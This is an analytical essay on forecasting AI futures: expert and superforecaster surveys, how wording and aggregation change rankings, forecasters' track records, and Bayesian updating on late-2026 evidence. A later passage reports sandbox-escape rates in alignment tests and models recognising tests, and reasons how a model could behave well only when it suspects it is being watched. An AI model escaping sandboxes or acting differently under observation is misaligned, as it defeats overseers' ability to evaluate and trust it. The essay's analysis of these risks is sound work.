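LEAP grew out of research that includes the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of the widely differing estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among general experts on existential risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the experts nor the superforecasters changed the other group's views much in four months, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that neither group had been more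 accurate overall on questions that could be checked by mid-2025.

The highest of these medians is more than 12 times the lowest, but by all of them, extinction is much less likely than survival. People can therefore disagree strongly about an outcome's probability and still agree on where it ranks.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why they disagreed. The worried group's median forecast for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. For a broader set of harms over the next thousand years (extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being), the medians were 40% and 30%.

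Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI will harm humanity was therefore about when the harm would happen and how bad it would be. The sceptics could rank continuity as the most likely outcome for 2100 and still expect AI to do severe damage eventually.

### Two groups asked about other things

In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, published a survey of foreign-policy experts about the world in 2035. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses. About 46% expected only two or three actors to be able to build the most advanced AI, while 54% expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to. Only 10% gave an answer near the middle of the scale.

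The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* attributes the split to rival beliefs about whether better AI will keep requiring more computing power, so that only a few can afford to build it, or whether new methods will make it cheap enough for many.

The order of these two futures depends on who answered. Among respondents who gave their age, 41% were 65 or older, and only 32% of that group expected concentration, compared with about 57% of the 129 respondents aged 35 to 64. With fewer older respondents, concentration would have come first. The council invited its own members and those of partner institutes, and 84% of the respondents who gave a location were in North America. Brandt and Segal don't present the sample as representative.

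Respondents agreed much more about governance. More than 80% expected countries' rules for AI to be fragmented, and only 5% thought domestic institutions were keeping up. These answers don't clearly favour any of the four outcomes, because institutions that fail to adapt could either slow the use of AI, as in the inertia outcome, or let AI systems take over decisions without much resistance. But they do make a coordinated halt to superintelligence look less likely, and Bensinger and colleagues argue that such a halt could prevent extinction.

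More than 70% of the foreign-policy experts also thought a serious AI accident would lead to more coherent governance, and only 9% expected it to make little difference. Their view is closer to that of Carlsmith, who expects governments to react strongly to a disaster, than to that of Soares, who doesn't. But they know more about how governments react than about how much warning a misaligned AI would give, so their answer helps with only the first part of that dispute.

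The closest thing to a ranking of outcomes after AGI comes from a survey of AI researchers. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results. Respondents had to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

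Respondents gave a median probability of 10% to "extremely good" outcomes and 5% to "extremely bad" ones, and 68% considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Many were unsure, since 48% of those who considered good outcomes more likely gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

These five results cover every possibility without overlapping, and the question assumes AI at least as capable as AGI, so it improves on the LEAP question about 2040 in both respects. But it sorts futures by how good they are. As with Alexander's figures, where a controlling utopia belongs depends on the respondent's values, and inertia and complementarity could both be "on balance good". The survey therefore can't show which of the four outcomes researchers consider most likely.

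### What people mean by "doom"

Newspapers often quote a single person's estimate of "p(doom)", the probability that AI leads to disaster. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people mean human extinction by it, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. The highest estimate it lists is 99.99%, from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The AI researcher Yann LeCun calls any estimate a wild guess but still considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which is a ranking without numbers of the kind Keynes described.

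The most quoted figure may be the 25% given by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that when a conference interviewer asked for his p(doom), Amodei, who disliked the term, gave "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well".

People often repeat Amodei's 25% estimate as a forecast of extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) kept his original wording but put it next to the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction, so readers could easily take them as answers to the same question. When the Forecasting Research Institute introduced its AI models' forecasts, it wrote that Amodei had estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. His quoted answer mentions neither extinction nor a date, and a permanent dictatorship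 backed by AI would also be a future in which things had gone really badly.

Amodei's two figures add up to 100%, most likely because the interviewer's question suggested two outcomes and he answered in those terms. Taken literally, the figures would leave no probability for a future that is merely all right and would almost rule out inertia.

### The disputed question about 2030

The first LEAP survey, in 2025, covered three possible levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues wrote in their original paper that the average expert gave "rapid" progress a 23% chance and "slow" progress a 28% chance, which left 49% for "moderate" progress. This seemed to rank moderate progress first, slow second and rapid third, but critics soon found two problems with that ranking.

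One criticism of the survey was that its list of scenarios had no option below "slow". In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and write three-minute songs as good as a major record label's. Robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that this was a lot of progress to use as a minimum, and that calling it slow could raise respondents' expectations.

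A LEAP report author replied that respondents had to pick the scenario that matched *best*, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and added that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. People who expected stagnation therefore had an option to choose, but the list of scenarios may still have influenced their answers.

Parts of the slow scenario now look modest. In May 2026, the testing organisation METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert about three hours. Doing half of all eight-hour jobs by 2030 would be a small advance on that, although the result gives no evidence about household robots.

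The other, more serious problem was that the percentages weren't probabilities. The institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. As Bouchard pointed out, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

The blogger titotal showed that even a perfect reasoner would answer the two questions with different numbers. The order of the scenarios can change too. Suppose someone gives slow progress 45%, moderate progress 35% and rapid progress 20%, and expects the panel to disagree somewhat whatever happens.

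| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's credence | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Votes expected if progress is slow | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Votes expected if progress is moderate | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Votes expected if progress is rapid | 5% | 35% | 60% |
| Votes expected overall | 35% | 44% | 21% |

The last row weights each row of votes by the person's credence in that kind of progress. For "moderate", it is 0.45 × 35% + 0.35 × 60% + 0.2 × 35%, or about 44%. This person thinks slow progress is most likely but should report that "moderate" will get the most votes, because it gets votes from people who disagree in either direction. The panel's average answers also put "moderate" first, but they don't show whether the experts considered moderate progress most likely.

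Respondents may not have reasoned like this. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. titotal concludes that nobody knows which question people thought they were answering.

The institute corrected the report within weeks. It now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that progress best matches the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, who leads the research, defended asking about votes on the grounds that researchers can check the answer in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "really" rapid. Karger also pointed out that the report's main findings rest on several other questions. Both points are fair, and titotal agrees that the rest of the report stands. The simplest solution is to ask for people's own probabilities as well as a question that can be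 scored, as titotal suggests.

The 2026 catastrophe forecasts avoid the second problem because respondents gave probabilities rather than vote shares. But the forecasts still depend on what respondents imagined when they read "slow" or "rapid".

### Small changes in wording

Grace and colleagues asked about full automation in two ways. One group of researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. Another group was asked the same about every *occupation* and gave a 50% chance only by 2116.

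An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. The 69-year gap might come partly from other differences between the questions. Only the first included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and only the second followed questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver. Grace and colleagues don't claim to know the cause, but the gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022.

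The choice of date could change the order of the outcomes. Someone who quotes 2047 can argue that people will stop being useful at work around the middle of the century, which counts against lasting complementarity, while someone who quotes 2116 can argue that complementarity could outlast everyone now working. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) found that people have quoted the 2047 date, which comes from the question about tasks, far more widely.

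Forecasts also depend on whether people give a year or a probability. Some researchers named the year by which they saw a 50% chance that machines could do every task, and the median answer was 20 years away. Others gave the probability that this would happen within 20 years, and their median was only 30%.

The largest known effect of format comes from the public survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament. When the college graduates in its sample had to complete "1 in X" instead of giving a percentage, their median estimate of extinction by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. Bouchard notes that their median estimate of human extinction from any cause by 2100 fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

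The change in format affected comparisons between risks much less than it affected the probabilities themselves. Extinction by AI made up 40% of the total probability of extinction in one format (2% out of 5%) and 50% in the other. This share can't logically exceed 100%, but it could have differed much more between the two formats. A person who can't say whether a risk is 5% or one in millions may still have a fairly steady opinion about how it compares with another risk. This is a reason to ask people for comparisons directly, which none of these surveys did.

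Wording may also affect a comparison. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. They asked others for the probability that this would happen because people couldn't control AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Yet 51% of the researchers asked about it gave a probability above 10%, compared with 47% of those asked the general question. A gap this small could be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as the errors Tversky and Kahneman found.

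### Turning many opinions into one order

Averages can hide disagreement within a panel. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in LEAP forecasts came from experts' own uncertainty and the rest from disagreement between them. For example, a quarter of the experts expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%.

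Anyone who wants a single order from such a group must decide how to combine the forecasts. The simplest way is the mean, but one extreme forecast can shift it a lot. The median does not depend on how far away the extreme forecasts are. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies all *n* people's odds together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back into a probability.

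Adamczewski shows how differently these methods treat small probabilities. If two people give an event 1% and 10%, the mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 3.2%. If the first person's forecast falls to 0.1%, the mean falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to about 1.0%, because it treats a tenfold difference between small probabilities as a large one. This sensitivity is an advantage only if the first person had good reasons for giving 0.1%.

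The three methods can put three different outcomes first. Suppose three forecasters give these credences, with a controlling utopia and the catch-all combined in the last column:

| | Extinction | Inertia | Complementarity | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 80% | 1% | 15% | 4% |
| Forecaster B | 6% | 40% | 34% | 20% |
| Forecaster C | 4% | 42% | 33% | 21% |
| Mean | 30% | 28% | 27% | 15% |
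| Median | 6% | 40% | 33% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 18% | 14% | 26% | 12% |

Extinction ranks first by the mean because forecaster A gives it such a high probability. Inertia ranks first by the median, which is not affected by how low A's probability for it is. Complementarity ranks first by the geometric mean of odds because nobody gives it a very low probability. No forecaster ranks complementarity first, so they would all reject this last order.

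Only the mean always adds up to 100%. The medians here add up to 99% and the last row to about 70%, so both would need rescaling. For this reason, the Forecasting Research Institute uses means when people divide 100% among several options, though it reports medians for most LEAP questions.

The choice between median and mean also affects real surveys. When AI Impacts asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every job, the median answer was 70 years. The mean was about 784,000 years because a few people gave enormous numbers. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, but their mean can still describe a view that hardly anyone holds. Adamczewski found that researchers' forecasts of full automation by 2100 formed one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%.

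In the 2022 tournament, the order of two extinction risks depends on which forecasts are compared. The forum post *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* compares forecasts of extinction by AI and by nuclear war up to 2100. On the usual averages, AI is the greater risk. But at the 5th percentile of forecasts above zero, which reflects the most optimistic of these forecasters, the risk from nuclear war is about seven times the risk from AI. A few forecasters consider extinction by AI almost impossible, while even optimists about nuclear war give extinction by nuclear war a slightly higher probability.

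Anyone who publishes an order based on a survey should therefore check whether it stays the same under another reasonable method. Extinction's low position holds up fairly well, since the outcome that includes extinction had a median of 5% and a mean of 9% in Grace and colleagues' survey, and neither is high enough to put extinction first. Nobody can run the same check on inertia, complementarity and a controlling utopia until someone asks a large panel to give each a probability.

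## What track records and present evidence can show

Forecasters disagree about the risk of extinction by a factor of ten or more, and nobody can check their answers for decades. But if one group has clearly done better on shorter-term questions, its ranking of distant outcomes might deserve more trust.

### Who underestimated AI progress

The 2022 tournament included 172 questions, and 38 had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later happened.

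| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than this, and the superforecasters were further off. But both groups were too optimistic about two climate technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It actually cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. The superforecasters came closer on both climate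 questions, which helps explain why the two groups were almost equally accurate overall.

Forecasters had made the same mistake about AI before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Experts and superforecasters both expected scores well below what AI achieved. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

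More recent forecasts were also too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several groups' predictions with the last 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were the main exception. They were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for six months ahead took six to 18 months.

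Todd's forecasts were bolder than most but still too low. Todd expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had solved 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher thought AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. Alexander (2026) calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* and reports that, that summer, top human and AI forecasters had given AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem within the year.

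Todd chose which forecasts to compare, so they aren't a random sample. But the tournament, Steinhardt's experiment and Todd's comparison cover different years and questions, and forecasters underestimated AI in all three.

They did much better on AI's wider effects. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Surprising capabilities with little economic change are what you would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption. The fit isn't perfect, because AI revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it had already reached $100 billion in July.

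### From speed to outcomes

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate participants didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates than the least accurate. So even if superforecasters expected AI to progress too slowly, this comparison doesn't show that they also underestimate the risk of extinction.

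This was a weak test, because the groups hardly differed in accuracy. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The no-change rule did well because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, so its success doesn't support a general assumption that little will change. It would have missed all four of the AI results.

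Narayanan and Kapoor accept that someone who has been good at predicting AI milestones will probably be good at predicting more of them. Ranking the outcomes after AGI is a different task, because it takes AGI as given. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, and extinction by then a 1% chance if it does, so her overall estimate of extinction by AGI is 0.4%. After seeing the progress of 2026, she raises the chance of AGI to 90%, which raises her overall estimate to 0.9%. But she still gives extinction a 1% chance *if* AGI arrives, so her ranking of the outcomes after AGI doesn't change.

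Todd reports that events have moved at 70–90% of the pace in the scenario AI 2027, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts. This accuracy doesn't make either of its two endings, an AI takeover and a utopia of sorts, more credible than the other, because both follow from the same early years.

In a small 2025 study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. The experts' median answer was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. When told to assume that AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the groups nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%.

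The experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about what would follow. The study covered four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of Covid and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use in a single year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but didn't close the gap.

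Mistakes about speed still matter for outcomes. Fast progress leaves less time for safety research and new laws, and Soares's example of what survival requires included at least 20 years to prepare. Also, a forecaster who expected slow progress for a general reason, such as that the world rarely changes quickly, may have dismissed extinction for the same reason. If that reason failed for speed, the forecaster should be less confident in dismissing extinction, but this doesn't make extinction more likely than, say, complementarity.

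Skill at forecasting ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones, which begin with "if". Alexander reports that AI forecasting systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The specialists Alexander spoke to thought these systems were still worse than top superforecasters at them. This is a reason to be cautious about AI models' forecasts of what AGI will do.

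The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to study the problem. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. The results may show how much accuracy forecasters lose on conditional questions, though a game is much simpler to predict than the real world.

### Why scores miss errors about rare events

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor give another reason not to rely on track records. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports it. G does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%. If the true chance of a disaster is one in a million, G's answer is 10,000 times too high.

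Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and F and G forecast different sets of events. Each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better score. They would each need about a trillion under the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't).

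The reason is that G's habit costs very little compared with ordinary luck. Call G's minimum ε, which is 0.01 here. Only a fraction ε of the events have true probabilities below ε, so F and G use different methods on just one event in a hundred. On those events, F's expected advantage under the logarithmic rule is itself only of order ε. Averaged over all events, the advantage is of order ε², or about 0.0001. Meanwhile, the variance of a single score is about 0.1, so luck typically shifts the average of *N* scores by

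√(0.1/*N*).

For luck to be smaller than F's advantage, *N* has to be of order 1/ε⁴, which is 100 million. Under the Brier score, the advantage is of order ε³, so *N* has to be of order 1/ε⁶, which is a trillion.

Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that nobody can detect this kind of overestimate in practice, because most of the luck comes from giving the two forecasters different events. If F and G answer the same questions, their scores differ on only one question in 100. The same calculation then shows that detecting the overestimate takes roughly 100,000 forecasts under either rule, or about 1,000 if every question is about an event with a true chance below 1%.

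Another, simpler check needs only one forecaster. Someone who answers 1% to 300 unrelated questions should expect about three of the events to happen. If none does, the answers were probably too high, because there would be only a 5% chance of that if 1% were right. Forecasting tournaments could ask more questions of this kind. But such a result would only suggest that the person overestimates rare events in general, and their estimate for AI could still be right.

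Forecasts of extinction can't be scored against the outcome, so the 2022 tournament rewarded participants partly for predicting one another's forecasts. Researchers had tried this method, called reciprocal scoring, on the effects of Covid policies, and it worked as well as ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor object that it works only if more effort brings people closer to the truth. Where there is little evidence to find, the easiest way to predict other people's answers is to start from the last published median, so participants may agree on a number without good grounds for it.

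The scoring problem matters more for policy than for the ranking. It makes a big difference to a government whether the risk of extinction is 1% or one in a million, but either way, extinction ranks below any outcome with a probability of 10%.

### How much an observation can change the odds

If track records can't settle whom to trust, people can look directly at what is happening and ask which outcomes it favours. An observation favours one outcome over another only if it was more likely on the assumption that the first outcome is coming. The exact rule is

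new odds = old odds × *P*(observation if A)/*P*(observation if B),

where the fraction is called the likelihood ratio.

Suppose someone thinks complementarity is three times as likely as extinction, so the odds are 3 to 1. They then learn that most companies still make little use of AI. They would have given this a probability of 0.9 if the world is heading for complementarity, and 0.8 if it is heading for extinction. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, so the new odds are 3 × 1.125, or about 3.4 to 1. The odds change little because the observation, though very likely under complementarity, was almost as likely under extinction. If its probability under extinction had been 0.1, the new odds would have been 27 to 1.

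Nineteen independent observations with a ratio of 1.125 would have about the same effect as the single strong one. But observations about AI are rarely independent. If few companies used AI heavily in October, that is probably still true in November, so a November report adds almost no new evidence to an October one.

In the table of AI results from the 2022 tournament, the experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying each group's four probabilities gives a combined figure about 65 times as high for the experts. This would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better if the results were independent, but a single cause, faster improvement in language models, could explain all four.

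### The evidence of late 2026

AI that matches skilled people at nearly all cognitive work doesn't exist yet, so nobody can observe its outcomes. But people can observe whether the causes that each outcome depends on are present.

The automation of AI research is the most important of these for the dispute over continuity, because Narayanan and Kapoor consider their thesis more likely to be wrong if AI systems start improving themselves in a closed loop. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures from a second OpenAI report, published in November. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour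 research tasks that agents finished without human help rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

Someone who expects a closed loop would have predicted a steep rise like this, but someone who expects people to remain the bottleneck could have predicted both the rise and the large differences between types of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development". The company had also written in September that overall research progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its measures of activity, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

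The figures are some evidence for the loop, since a plateau would have counted against it. Suppose someone gives the rise a 0.9 probability if a closed loop is coming and 0.6 if it isn't. A 50% credence in the loop then rises to 60%. In the earlier example, continuity had a 30% chance with recursive self-improvement and 90% without it, so its overall probability falls from 60% to 54%. Success on open-ended projects that take a month would be stronger evidence, because that is where the experts and superforecasters in METR's study came to agree about speed.

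Business use of AI is growing but still limited. About a quarter of US businesses used AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms did, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effects on jobs and productivity have been small so far. They think most of the transition is probably still to come.

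These figures fit inertia and complementarity well. They also fit extinction and a controlling utopia, because neither requires AI to spread through ordinary firms first. The figures are mainly evidence against the prediction that AI would have transformed the economy by 2026.

GDP is an even less useful guide. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building data centres has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%. Investment in them exceeds its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but companies import most of the equipment. Adding the stock market boom brings the effect to about 0.6%. Both effects come from spending, and companies would have spent the same money even if they were wrong about what AI will be able to do. Higher productivity would be better evidence about AI itself, but Furman finds the signs of it "debatable and not large".

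Furman's own forecast is closer to continuity. In an interview with the Chinese business outlet Yicai (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*), Furman expects annual labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. Most companies, Furman says, have not adopted AI on a large scale. Some have hired people to work out how to use it and are less productive for now, and perhaps a tenth have already made large gains. If the other companies catch up, productivity could grow faster even without better AI.

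Ten per cent growth would be strong evidence that transformation is coming, but its absence is only weak evidence for continuity. Suppose such growth by 2026 had a 20% chance if transformation is coming and a 1% chance if continuity is. Observing it would have multiplied the odds in favour of transformation by 20. Not observing it multiplies the odds in favour of continuity by only 0.99/0.8, or about 1.24.

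Alignment tests offer more direct evidence about the risk of extinction. Anthropic puts its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, and records how often they use passwords or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and the newer Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to a Help Net Security article of November 2026. We would expect a drop like this if developers are learning to make AI safe.

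But we might see the same thing if models are learning to recognise tests. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment test in 96% of cases. Suspicion at that rate could hide a serious problem. If a model broke out of a sandbox in 40% of the cases it took to be real, and never when it suspected a test, it would break out in only 0.04 × 40% = 1.6% of scenarios, and look safer than Mythos 5.2 did. Bad results are therefore stronger evidence than good ones, because a dangerous model has more reason to look safe than a safe model has to look dangerous.

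Even perfectly reliable good results would not favour complementarity over a controlling utopia, since successful alignment makes both more likely at extinction's expense.

To combine all this evidence, a reader could start again from odds of 3 to 1 for complementarity over extinction. The probabilities below are only illustrative. Business use and growth share a row because they are largely the same evidence.

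| Observation | If complementarity is coming | If extinction is coming | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents finish many more research tasks | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| Business use and growth effects are modest | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.13 |
| Models do better on alignment tests | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 |

The three ratios multiply to 0.96, so the odds fall from 3:1 to about 2.9:1. The order would reverse only if the combined ratio were below one third. Even someone who gave the rise in research automation a probability of only 0.25 under complementarity would end up at 1.2:1, still favoring complementarity. The order therefore comes mostly from what people believed before they saw the evidence from 2026.

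### Looking for a decisive question

Some future observation might be more useful, and researchers have twice tried to identify one. One attempt was the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration between 11 worried participants and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, while the worried participants were all specialists whom the institute found through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

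A group worried about existential catastrophe and a group of sceptics looked for cruxes, questions that would mostly have answers by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of an existential catastrophe by 2100 as much as possible. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down without human help. The sceptics weren't persuaded by theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would move them. The worried group would be less worried if nobody had found these abilities by 2030.

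Even so, the institute expected one of the best questions to close the gap between the two groups by only about 5%, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points separating the median pair of participants. Discussion during the project didn't narrow the gap much either. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and many participants said the arguments they had heard were not the reason for these changes.

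A good question can leave two forecasters about as far apart as before, on average, because one answer would widen the gap between them and the other would narrow it. Suppose an alarming discovery has a 50% chance of happening by 2030 if a catastrophe is coming and a 5% chance if it isn't. One forecaster starts with a 20% probability of catastrophe and the other with 0.12%. If the discovery happens, their estimates rise to 71% and 1.2%, and the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 70. If it doesn't, their estimates fall to about 12% and 0.06%, and the gap shrinks to 12 points. The first forecaster gives the discovery a 14% chance, so by that estimate the average future gap is still almost 20 points.

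The questions people discuss most often, AI's near-term economic effects and its progress in many capabilities, didn't seem to be strong cruxes, and most of the figures from late 2026 are about these questions. Both groups already expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. They disagreed about how long it would take after that for AI to go far beyond human ability, whether it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The worried group's median date for AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

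Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of reference class. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents when humans arrived. No result due by 2030 would show which comparison is right. One of the more informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds, so some participants may have relied on each other's judgement as much as on evidence about AI.

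McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, and asked each for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction before 2100. They defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000. The interviews produced 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their view of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen.

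The researchers used these answers to calculate how informative each question was, as a percentage of the most informative one possible, which would simply reveal whether AI causes extinction. An event that would change everything but almost certainly won't happen scores low, because people don't expect to learn much from it. The five best questions were these:

| Question | Due | Share of maximum |
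|---|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual | 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of money, movement or a vote | 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 2030 | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 2030 | 1.37% |

These scores are low, but popular questions on forecasting websites scored much lower. The best of ten such questions scored 0.28%, and one about whether machines would match human intelligence scored 0.14%. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The results come from only eight people, who made difficult estimates quickly, so the exact scores don't deserve much weight.

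A yes to the top question may also come too late to be a useful warning, because AI would already have killed people on a large scale and governments would have failed to respond. The same event wouldn't persuade everyone, either. Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while experts also cared about whether researchers had succeeded in aligning AI. Good news about alignment might therefore reassure the experts without affecting the superforecasters much.

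Both studies focused on catastrophe and extinction, so they offer little help with ranking inertia, complementarity and a controlling utopia. The question about money, movement and votes comes closest to helping. One way it could resolve positively is if AI systems prevented at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. That would suggest AI was starting to rule, but it would be little evidence that people were living well under it.

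Most of the adversarial collaboration's questions are due to be answered in 2030, as are the first of the interview questions. Until then, researchers can't check whether participants change their minds as they predicted. The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament is also due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

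## Choosing what to do when the order is unsettled

A homeowner buys fire insurance even though she doesn't think a fire is the most likely thing to happen this year. She buys it because a fire would ruin her and the insurance would help a great deal if one broke out. People preparing for life after AGI can reason the same way.

### What makes an outcome worth working on

One way to compare projects is to give each a weight based on the outcome it is meant for:

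weight = probability of the outcome × what is at stake × the difference the project makes

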